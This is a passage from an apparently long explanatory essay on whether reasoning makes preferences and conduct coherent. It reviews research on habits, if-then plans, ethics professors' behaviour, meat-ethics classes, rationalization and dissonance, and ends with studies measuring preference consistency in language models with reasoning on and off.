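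The questionnaire studies also rarely capture conflicts between habit and intention. Most people who habitually take the bus intend to take it, so a study may include few people with a strong habit and a firm intention to stop. Without those people, a weak statistical link between intention and behaviour might mean only that nearly everyone intended the same thing. The popcorn experiment avoids this problem because the researchers created the conflict, and it does not rely on self-report to show that people ate food they disliked. It is good evidence that habit can override preference, but it does not show how often this happens at home.

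### Plans that borrow the mechanism of habit

A person might choose in advance which situation will trigger which behaviour. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called such a plan an *implementation intention*. It has the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X", whereas an ordinary intention has the form "I intend to reach Z". A student who intends to eat less meat might plan, "If I am in the lunch queue tomorrow, I will take the vegetarian dish."

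The plan is supposed to work in two steps. Naming a situation beforehand keeps it in the student's mind, so she is more likely to notice it when it comes. Tying an act to that situation helps her start the act quickly, without having to decide again while she is hungry and the burgers are in front of her. She deliberated at a calmer moment, like the diners in Schelling's example who ordered lunch at 9:30. But she can still choose a burger, so her plan depends on a link in memory rather than on a dining room limiting the menu. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*, acknowledge that psychologists do not yet fully understand the processes involved.

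The best evidence that a sentence someone says to herself can control what she does later comes from Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006). In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, they pooled 94 tests and found that making a plan had an average effect of 0.65 on reaching a goal. An effect of that size means that about 74 of every 100 people who made a plan did better at reaching their goal than the average person who had not. The effect is nearly twice as large as the one Webb and Sheeran found on behaviour when intentions were strengthened.

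Several things suggest that the original average of 0.65 is too high. Psychologists have now run more than 600 tests, and the average effect ranges from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome, so 0.65 is near the top of the range. One estimate for cutting down on alcohol is 0.31. Small experiments that find little effect are also less likely to be published, which raises the published average. And many outcomes are self-reported by people who know they made a plan and can guess what the experimenter hopes to hear.

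Large experiments in ordinary settings tend to find much smaller effects. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported an experiment in which a company's employees received reminders about free flu vaccinations. Among employees who received a plain reminder, 33.1% got vaccinated. Adding a space for employees to write the date and time they planned to go raised this by 4.2 percentage points, a *d* of about 0.1 on the scale used above. A space for the date alone made no clear difference. The experiment may slightly understate the effect of planning, because many employees may have left the space blank, whereas laboratory participants usually do as they are asked. But it better shows what happens when someone merely suggests making a plan.

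The effect may also be weaker when people have to keep acting on the plan. When Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) had people schedule their gym visits over a couple of weeks, attendance did not rise. Getting vaccinated takes one act on one day, while exercising regularly means overcoming the same temptations repeatedly, often when the planned hour turns out to be inconvenient.

Plans work best when they have the if-then form, when people rehearse them, and when people already want to reach the goal. The last condition limits what we can learn about coherence from plans. A plan can make someone act on a wish she already has, and so bring her deeds closer to her words, but it does not settle which of two conflicting wishes she should have. Schelling's smoker, who wants both to quit and to smoke, could form an efficient plan for getting to the shop to buy cigarettes before it shuts.

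### Do ethics professors behave better?

Professional ethicists spend years reasoning about which aims are worth having, so they are an obvious group to study for broader effects of such reasoning. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They checked voting records, sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, listened for slamming doors at conferences, and counted the cups that audiences left behind. They also asked professors about matters such as giving blood and phoning their mothers.

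Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, pooled 17 measures comparing the behaviour of ethicists with that of other philosophers. They counted bad behaviour, by the usual norms, in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. Ethicists replied to 62% of the study's emails and the other philosophers to 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, but ethicists may not have taken them. Some of the norms are debatable, and the emails and conference observations make up most of the total. When the researchers gave all 17 measures equal weight, the two groups still differed by less than one percentage point.

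Meat-eating is the most interesting item, because the groups disagreed about it so much. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, give these figures from a survey of 573 professors, which asked only about the meat of mammals:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
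| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average number of meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but only eight percentage points less likely to have eaten it the evening before (37% against 45%), a difference that could be due to chance. The bottom two rows look better for the ethicists, but questions about general habits leave more room for flattering answers. Of the people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when accurate answers would have put the figure at 14% at most. Even so, a larger share of ethicists than of other professors may really be vegetarian. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries gave mostly similar results, except that ethicists there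 were more often vegetarian.

The professors' views on eating meat had some connection with what they ate. Among ethicists who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. But ethicists were not generally better at matching their conduct to their views. Their opinions about voting were a better predictor of how often they voted than other professors' opinions were (a correlation of 0.36 for ethicists and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy). For charity, the correlation was lower for ethicists (0.33) than for professors outside philosophy (0.62). Philosophers who did not specialise in ethics were the most consistent about keeping in touch with their mothers. Averaged over all the topics, the correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, and the differences were not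 significant.

Schwitzgebel and Rust set out several possibilities that such data might help to separate. If moral reflection improves conduct, ethicists should behave better and live up to their views more closely. If people mostly use it to justify what they already do, ethicists should again be more consistent, but only because their views have shifted to fit their conduct. The survey results matched neither account. Ethicists held stricter opinions on some topics, but they behaved much the same as others and were no more consistent. The results fit best with the idea that reflection can change what people believe without having much effect on what they do. In a related essay, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013), Rust and Schwitzgebel treat their findings as a challenge, though not a decisive one, to the view that intellectual reasoning has great power over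 people's moral lives.

A comparison of professions cannot establish this, because the professors chose their own fields. People might take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, in which case reflection could have improved them to the average. Or a professor might have changed her diet after an undergraduate course, along with many classmates who went into other fields, and then changed little over the next thirty years. The data also don't show what ethicists would do if they stopped reflecting. The comparison does make it unlikely that a career spent reasoning about ethics produces a large, general improvement in conduct, since 17 varied measures ought to have picked up some of it.

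### A class on the ethics of eating meat

An experiment with students can provide better evidence about causes. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. The other read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group then had a 50-minute discussion and received a link to an optional video. Schwitzgebel, with the professors in mind, predicted that the class on meat would have no detectable effect on what students ate, while his two co-authors predicted that it would.

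His co-authors were right. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, covering the weeks before and after the discussion. Among purchases large enough to be a meal ($4.99 or more), the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

Something other than the argument might have been responsible for the first experiment's result, because all the discussion leaders for the meat group were vegetarians and many of the students had watched footage of factory farms. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore ran a second experiment in which most of the leaders ate meat and only half the classes saw the footage. They compared the students' receipts with those of students not taking the courses.

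| Share of purchases containing meat | All purchases: before | All purchases: after | $4.99 or more: before | $4.99 or more: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: meat class | 28% | 25% | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment: charity class | 28% | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment: meat class with film | 30% | 21% | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment: meat class without film | 30% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
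| Second experiment: not on the courses | 31% | 30% | 52% | 53% |

Students bought less meat whether or not their discussion leader was a vegetarian. The film's effect is harder to assess because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class. Among students who did not see the film, the fall in meat buying was barely significant across all purchases and not significant across larger ones. Yet the film made no detectable difference to what students said they believed. Overall, the proportion who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the rise was at least as large among those who had not seen the film. If the difference in purchases is real, the film may have changed how students reacted to meat without changing their moral view of eating it.

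The first experiment also suggests that students did not simply adopt a belief and then act on it. After the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But agreement correlated only 0.13 with buying less meat, and even a stated plan to choose other food correlated only 0.22. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have changed their plans rather than their beliefs, for example by finally acting on an opinion they already held, while others may have found ham less appealing. Classmates may also have made eating less meat seem normal.

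In the first experiment, average meat purchases fell because many students cut down somewhat. Among the 38 students who bought little meat afterwards, the researchers found only one who had clearly switched from buying meat to buying only vegetarian meals. In the second experiment, even students who said they would give up factory-farmed meat for at least a month, or eat it no more than once a week, still bought meat in 17% of their purchases.

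The researchers cannot attribute the whole change to the class, because assignment was only roughly random in the first experiment and the comparison students in the second were not on the courses at all. They registered their analysis of the receipts in advance only in the second experiment. The receipts cover only some campus restaurants, so students could have bought meat elsewhere. The researchers also gave students in the first experiment a $10 voucher for another restaurant. In both groups, 10% of those who used it bought something without meat, but only a third of the students used it, so this result is weak evidence against an effect. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the class reduced meat purchases for at least several weeks, but not that the argument alone caused the reduction.

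How long such a change lasts is uncertain. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) gave economics students a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases but, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, drifted back over the academic year. In 2023, however, Jalil and colleagues reported a reduction that lasted three years.

Other attempts to persuade people to eat less meat give reason for caution about all these results. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a post summarising a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no persuasive message is yet a well-validated way to reduce overall consumption of meat and animal products. The meta-analysis does not settle the matter either, because two evaluators criticised its methods, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein,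 Capitán and Jan, 2025).

### Single habits and general principles

The findings on the professors and the students conflict less than they appear to. The class concerned one kind of purchase, which the students made several times a week and could easily recognise. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as the topic partly for this reason. A student who has decided to avoid meat knows when the decision applies, whereas one who has decided to "be kinder" has to work out each day what that requires.

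The charity class offers a rough comparison. Its students read an equally forceful argument against spending money on luxuries while people die of poverty, but luxuries, unlike meat, are not something people give up at one particular counter. Afterwards, these students were less inclined than the meat group to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or the article may have widened their idea of luxury to include things they didn't want to give up, such as restaurant meals. Nobody had asked the students about their plans beforehand, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

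Reasoning seems to work best when it leads a person to change a cue, fix a plan in advance, or alter a single identifiable habit. Planning a date and time helped employees get a single vaccination, but scheduling gym visits did not make people go more often. Students' intentions influenced their behaviour more after a move had removed old cues. However, no experiment has directly compared these narrower uses of reasoning with broader reflection, and the studies differ in many other ways.

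Researchers may also find narrow effects because narrow behaviour is what they can measure. Purchase records can show whether a student bought fewer burgers after thinking about suffering, but not whether she became more patient with her flatmates, so reflection could have wide effects that don't appear in these records. The best available check is Schwitzgebel and Rust's research on ethics professors, which covered behaviour ranging from voting to littering. The closest it came to finding a broad effect was that people at sessions on environmental ethics left less rubbish behind.

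## Why people explain their conduct more than they unify it

A single class on meat can change what students buy for lunch, yet ethics professors behave much like their colleagues. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what reasoning in words is for, and so about when it should change what people want. Some think that people reason mainly for an audience. Others think that reflection can ease conflicts between desires, or that it creates new ones. The psychologist Fiery Cushman makes the most hopeful case in *Rationalization is rational* (2020), arguing that people who invent reasons for their own behaviour can end up with useful new goals.

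### Reasoning for an audience

Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, proposed in 2001, holds that a moral judgement usually comes from a quick feeling that an act is right or wrong. The person then looks for reasons, chiefly to give to other people. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Most people say this was wrong and mention birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer points out that the story rules these out, many people drop those reasons but still say it was wrong.

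Haidt accepted that people can reason their way to a new judgement on their own, but he thought this was rare outside philosophy. He thought people's judgements change more often because someone else says or shows them something that triggers a new feeling. If he was right, private reflection should change people's motives little, while a vivid conversation or film might change them a lot. The meat experiments fit this fairly well, since the film seemed to change what students bought but not what they believed.

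Critics reply that people's reasons influence their judgements more than this suggests. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm, so they had not run out of reasons. In a commentary on Cushman, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer describe interviews about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study, 81% called this wrong, and nearly half of them explained that the victim had no part in the situation. In the second, the victim had tried to kill the five, and only 27% called pushing him wrong. People in the first study had therefore identified something that did affect their judgements. But the victim's guilt could also have triggered a quick feeling, so the interviews don't establish that reasoning came first.

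In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber extend the idea beyond morality. They argue that people reason to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. This theory predicts that people will be easily satisfied with their own arguments and much harder on everyone else's. Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the choice-blindness researchers. They had people solve logic problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

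Someone thinking alone, then, will mostly find support for what she already wants, and will do better if she has to face someone who disagrees. Under the theory, she also has a reason to live up to her explanations. In another commentary on Cushman, Sacha Altay and Mercier argue that someone who justifies an act tells her listeners that she will keep following the same values, and that she will lose their trust if she doesn't. People should therefore become more consistent where others can check. This might explain why ethics professors match their conduct to their views no better than other people do, since readers of their articles rarely see how they behave.

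Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. Research on if-then plans supports him, since it shows that a sentence people say only to themselves can change what they do. Mercier and Sperber's theory can explain why people produce weak arguments when they reason alone, but that doesn't mean solitary thinking has no effect on conduct.

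### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from conflict between a person's desires at different times. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people and other animals discount the future steeply at short delays and more gently at long ones. A simple version of his formula divides the size of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose that Schelling's smoker values an evening cigarette at 60, which he gets at once, and a night without one at 100, which he gets a day later as easier breathing. Seen from tonight, the next four evenings look like this:

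| Evening | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 30 | 33 |
| In two days | 20 | 25 |
| In three days | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 128 |

A smoker prefers to smoke tonight and abstain on all later evenings. He will have the same preference tomorrow, so he will never stop. But if he expects to do on the next three evenings whatever he does tonight, he has to compare the total value of smoking on all four evenings with that of abstaining on all four, and abstaining is slightly better. Ainslie calls such a policy a personal rule and describes it as a bargain between successive interests, each of which controls the person for a while. The smoker abstains tonight because breaking the rule would make his later interests likely to break it too.

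Verbal reflection helps a smoker state a rule against smoking and recognise that it applies tonight. It also helps him argue that tonight is an exception because the day went badly, which lets him smoke without expecting to smoke tomorrow. Ainslie's theory therefore predicts that the same verbal skill will sometimes strengthen self-control and sometimes undermine it. Even when the rule holds, it makes his conduct more unified but not his desires, because he still wants the cigarette.

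The arithmetic does not depend on language. Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger reward when one choice settled three rewards in a row. Rats need an experimenter to tie the choices together, but a person can do it by adopting a rule. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that such a rule should not work on a clear-headed person. Smoking tonight may be evidence that the smoker will smoke tomorrow, but it does not force him to, so he could enjoy this cigarette and still abstain from the next. Ainslie can answer that people do lose confidence in their resolutions when they break them. This could explain why the rule works without showing that it is rational.

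The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that reflection also adds to the conflicts between people's desires. An animal that wants food cannot judge that want, but a person can want a cigarette and also want not to want it, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire. Stanovich points out that the person can resolve this conflict by changing either the craving or their opinion of it. People may therefore look less coherent than simpler animals partly because they hold themselves to more demanding standards.

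Simpler animals are less coherent than this contrast implies. In 2002 Sharoni Shafir and colleagues reported that adding an inferior option changed the choices of honeybees and jays, much as the white lottery changed the students'. Ainslie found in 1974 that a few pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented a later temptation from appearing, so even a pigeon's preferences can conflict over time. But Stanovich is probably right that a pigeon doesn't disapprove of itself. His argument implies that someone who begins to reflect may at first report more inner conflict, even if her behaviour hasn't changed.

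### How an invented reason can become a goal

Cushman defines rationalization as rational action in reverse. Someone planning an act starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do, while someone rationalizing has already acted, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. This can be useful because people act from instinct, habit and social norms as well as from reasoning. Natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these other sources of action to be useful, so an act from one of them can carry information that the person has never put into a belief. If every act came either from sound reasoning or from a mistake, rationalizing would mainly give people false beliefs and misguided desires.

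Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes sees one and jumps back. She jumped by instinct, but she now looks for a belief that would explain it. Cushman describes this inference with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation once the evidence is in:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

An explanation of an act is more credible if it was plausible to start with and would have made the act likely. Suppose a woman jumps back from a snake. Beforehand, she thought there was a 20% chance that snakes bite and a 0.01% chance that they shoot crossbows (Cushman's example of a silly explanation), and that otherwise they are harmless. She would jump back from either danger 90% of the time and from a harmless animal 10% of the time. Multiplying the prior chance of each possibility by the chance that she would jump gives 0.18 for biting,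 0.00009 for crossbows and 0.08 for harmlessness. Dividing each result by their total raises the probability of biting from 20% to 69%, but that of crossbows only from 0.01% to about 0.03%.

A woman who jumps away from a snake by instinct may later explain that she thought it would bite. She is wrong about why she jumped, because she had no such belief, but her explanation still leads her to something true about snakes, since the instinct evolved among animals that snakes could kill. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a useful fiction. Computer scientists use the same kind of inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, to work out what rewards would explain an agent's behaviour. Cushman suggests that simpler mental processes may come close to the same answer, without claiming that people do the calculations.

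Cushman argues that habits can teach people something, even though habits and plans start from the same rewards, because the two estimate value differently. A chess player who plans has to look ahead through possible moves, and soon there are too many to consider. Habit learning happens after a win, by strengthening the moves that led to it. A habit can therefore reflect the value of an action that the person never managed to calculate. It may also be useful because of facts that the person has forgotten or never noticed.

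In one example, a tennis player often runs to the net after serving, a habit she formed because it has won her points. When she asks herself why she does it, she says that she wanted to hit the next ball while her opponent was still off balance. She had no such aim at the time, but it would make good sense of what she did, and she adopts it. She can then use the aim in planning and pursue it in several ways, whereas her habit was only a movement triggered by a situation. On a slow court where running in fails, for instance, she might look for another way to catch her opponent off balance.

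The same process could work with norms. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. In Cushman's account, a woman who follows the custom and then asks herself why might conclude that the food is dangerous. She would then have a reason not to give it to her baby or to a sick relative, although the custom covers neither.

Cushman's model is the best human model of a heuristic turning into a goal, but it turns one habit into one goal. A person with ten habits could end up with ten goals, and the inference doesn't make those goals consistent with each other. In his reply to the commentators, Cushman adds a process that brings beliefs, desires and habits into line, giving priority to whichever source is most trustworthy. He compares this to a company with headquarters in both New York and Los Angeles. Moving everyone to Topeka would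 make the company coherent, but it would do better to find out which office performs better and move the other one there. He leaves open how the mind would decide which source to trust, and long-range unity depends on that decision.

### What the commentators doubted

The journal published Cushman's article with 26 commentaries, several of which criticize his examples. Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach argue that habits give people nothing to rationalize. When a habit works as intended, the person already has the belief and desire that explain it. When it misfires, as when someone switches on the light in a room where a baby is asleep, she says that she forgot about the baby rather than concluding that she wanted the light. Cushman replies that people form some habits purely from a history of reward, without any belief about why the action is rewarded. That seems right, though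 he has not shown that people go on to find the missing belief.

The Fijian example has a more basic problem. Dahl and Waltzer looked up the original interviews and found that most of the mothers already believed the seafood could harm their babies. Those beliefs may have begun as rationalizations, but the mothers could equally have learned about the danger from the people who taught them the custom.

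Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka worry that the process would run out of control. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road rather than the river because of some impulse he can't identify. He explains this by supposing that he is afraid of the river, and so becomes a little afraid. The next day he has both the fear and the original impulse, so he avoids the river more strongly than the fear alone would explain. He infers that he must be more afraid than he thought, and after enough walks he is terrified. He could avoid this by remembering that he had already accounted for the impulse, but it is hard to see how he would do that if, as Cushman's theory holds, he doesn't know the impulse is there.

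Other commentators say that Cushman has picked the wrong kind of rationalization. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who receives $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that the cashier is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, and keeps the money. She finds her reasons before she acts, and selfishness guides her search. If someone refutes one reason, she will find another, because none of them was why she wanted the money. Cushman accepts that people do this, but separates self-serving rationalization from the self-benefiting kind he had in mind. He does not know whether the same mental process produces both. If it does, a person who gets better at finding the sense in her habits may also get better at excusing herself.

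The evidence that rationalizing changes people's attitudes is weaker than its fame suggests. Tom Stafford points out that when people in one experiment believed they had chosen a holiday destination, their ratings moved by about 0.07 on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that experimenters usually assign such choices at random, so a sensible person should learn almost nothing from them. A traveller who feels drawn to Greece while reading the brochures might learn much more by asking why. The reply is fair, but it leaves his theory with little support, because the theory predicts very little change in the best-controlled experiments.

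Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall raise a similar difficulty in their work on choice blindness. Some of their participants accepted a picture they had not chosen, explained why they liked it, and later went back to their original choice. The researchers ask whether these people, who ignored their own arguments, made the best use of the information in their first decision. On Cushman's theory they may well have, since the original choice reflected something real about their tastes and the explanation did not.

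### Justifying an act to reduce discomfort

People may also change their attitudes to relieve discomfort. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs or desires, and they tend to change the attitude because they can't undo the action. In the classic experiment, published in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a tedious task and paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was interesting. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale, with 20 students in each group. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students who got $1 could feel better only by deciding that they had not really lied.

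Unlike Cushman's process, this one can work even when the act contains no useful information. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues in his commentary that it mainly protects people's good opinion of themselves. He cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined than people who had eaten cashews to believe that cows have emotions. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones suggest a more practical purpose. Someone torn between two courses of action does neither well, so it can help to commit fully to one, even if the other was slightly better. Both accounts predict greater coherence, but around whatever the person happens to have done.

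The induced-compliance experiment, the method behind much of this research, has since failed to produce a predicted effect in a very large test. Researchers using this method get people to argue against their own view, and either stress that they are free to refuse or simply tell them to do it. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free will change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the experimenter. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Stressing the freedom to refuse made no significant difference to how much attitudes changed. They report that the result held across laboratories, ways of measuring attitudes and rules for excluding participants.

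However, people who had argued against their own view did change their attitudes more than people who had written a neutral essay. The replication therefore undermines the usual explanation, discomfort about a free choice, more than the idea that producing arguments can change the person who produces them. Even without that discomfort, the writers may have persuaded themselves by thinking of new points, inferred their opinion from what they had just written, or felt awkward about contradicting it a few minutes later. In each case, the experimenter's instructions determined which way their attitudes moved, so the change does not show that reflection had uncovered what they wanted.

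Some of the evidence for dissonance also suggests that people don't need words to bring their preferences into line with their choices. Cushman cites studies in which people came to prefer what they had chosen even though they could not remember choosing it, and the Harmon-Joneses cite capuchin monkeys that came to like treats less after rejecting them. Early studies of this kind need careful reading because it was hard to tell new preferences from old ones. But if monkeys do adjust their tastes to fit their choices, a person's spoken reasons may accompany such a change without causing it.

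### Evidence that would separate the theories

Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle complain in their commentary that Cushman offers surprisingly little evidence that rationalizing helps. If he is right, they write, people should plan better when they practice explaining their past actions more, and worse when something prevents them from explaining them. They mention that cognitive behavioural therapy, which may encourage such explanations, improves problem solving. But therapists also do many other things, and people who repeatedly go over their past actions are more likely to be anxious or depressed than to plan well.

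An experimenter could test this more directly by using rewards to teach people a habit in a game, without telling them why it works. Some people would learn a habit that suits the game, and others an arbitrary one. Some would then explain their habit privately, some would explain it to an audience, and the rest would do an unrelated task. Finally, the experimenter would block the habitual move. Anyone who had turned the habit into a goal should look for another way to reach it, while anyone who had merely found a good excuse would have no reason to. The theories lead to different expectations:

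| Theory | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Haidt | Little change from explaining alone, more from an exchange that stirs new feelings |
| Mercier and Sperber | More lasting change when other people hear the explanation |
| Ainslie | More self-control only when people treat the next choice as a precedent |
| Stanovich | More reported conflict, whether or not behaviour changes |
| Cushman | Better planning after explaining a useful habit, even in private, and little effect from an arbitrary one |
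| Dissonance theory | New attitudes to fit even an arbitrary habit, especially one that clashes with people's beliefs |

More than one of these explanations could be true, since people might rationalize their tennis in the way Cushman describes and their spending in the way Dana describes. The experiment would also need a second test some weeks later, because the students who revised their lottery choices lost much of their new consistency within a month.

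Testing for unity would require at least two habits. The experimenter could teach people one habit best explained by caution and another best explained by ambition, then put them in a new situation where the two conflict. If reflection only gives each habit its own reason, people should explain both fluently and follow whichever one the situation triggers. If Cushman's revised theory is correct, people who have reflected should increasingly follow the aim behind the habit that has served them better, including in situations where neither habit applies.

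## Whether reasoning makes a language model's preferences consistent

Researchers can run many language models with reasoning turned on or off, but they cannot switch off a person's ability to reason in words. They can also give a model the same choice thousands of times, each time in a fresh session, so that it cannot repeat a remembered answer as a person in a lottery experiment might. In these tests, saying that a model prefers A to B means only that it tends to choose A.

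### What a fitted utility function can hide

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They then fitted a utility function to the choices, assuming that a model picks whichever outcome scores higher after random noise is added to both scores. More capable models made more consistent choices, and the researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

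A set of scores can fit a model's choices well and still hide a cycle in them, because the fit treats the cycle as noise. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 58% of the time. The best-fitting scores are equal for all three options, so they predict 50% for every pair. Each prediction is only 8 percentage points off, which looks like a good fit, but the scores don't show that the choices form a cycle.

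The fit also covers only the outcomes on the researchers' list. *Incoherent Values?* therefore tests whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases, and in particular whether a model that chooses an option still chooses it when that option is improved.

### Making one option steadily better

To run this test, the researchers took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder that varied in one respect, such as a generator's quality, from poor to excellent. People reviewed the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the steps ran clearly from worse to better. These checks left 100 of the 146 ladders.

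Each model then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, seeing the two options in both orders. One ladder and one rival outcome give a curve of seven win rates. The paper illustrates a pass and a failure with these curves:

| Step on the ladder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

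The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4 against the same rival, although step 5 is better. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the share without a single drop. Unclear ladders are unlikely to explain many failures, because models chose the better step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

The researchers tested six models with reasoning both off and on. They also recorded how many curves had a statistically clear upward trend.

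| | Never falls: reasoning off | Never falls: reasoning on | Clear upward trend: reasoning off | Clear upward trend: reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
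| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model by 17 to 33 points. With reasoning on, even Nano, the smallest, did better than the full-size model with reasoning off. But Opus gained only four points and Nemotron two, and GLM lost nine. The paper's general conclusion that reasoning makes models less incoherent therefore rests mostly on the GPT-5.4 results.

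GPT-5.4 Mini had more consistent preferences than the full-size GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and on, whereas Mazeika's results would suggest that larger models are more consistent. The researchers wonder whether distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the small model's preferences more consistent, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Part of the gain from reasoning may also come from the models' choices becoming more one-sided, rather than from better-ordered preferences. A curve passes if it never falls, so a model that rejects all seven steps every time passes with a flat line at zero. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a clear upward trend dropped in all six models. Opus, which had the highest score, also had notably flat average curves. A model can coherently prefer the survival of a species to any generator, however good, but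 a flat curve cannot show that it took the generator's quality into account.

The effect also varied by topic. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Because reasoning helped least where the model was least consistent, the researchers infer that it brings out values a model already has and does not create new ones. But the result for religion comes from a single ladder, and the pattern is reversed across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, where Nano was the least consistent and gained the most.

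The lowest score, 10%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant. But knowing which step was on offer still helped to predict its choices on 99 of the 100 ladders. The model tended to favour better versions but did not rank them reliably, so a broad test of whether it "has preferences" would give a much more favourable result than the ladder test does.

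### Several rankings in one model

A model could also make inconsistent choices because it has several rankings, each consistent on its own. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compare such a model to a group that decides by majority vote, like the company boards that Bales mentions.

The researchers first checked whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices of seven models. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that A beats C at least 70% of the time. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities was bigger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even with the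 wording and the order of the options held fixed.

In one example, the model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues model such choices with this formula:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

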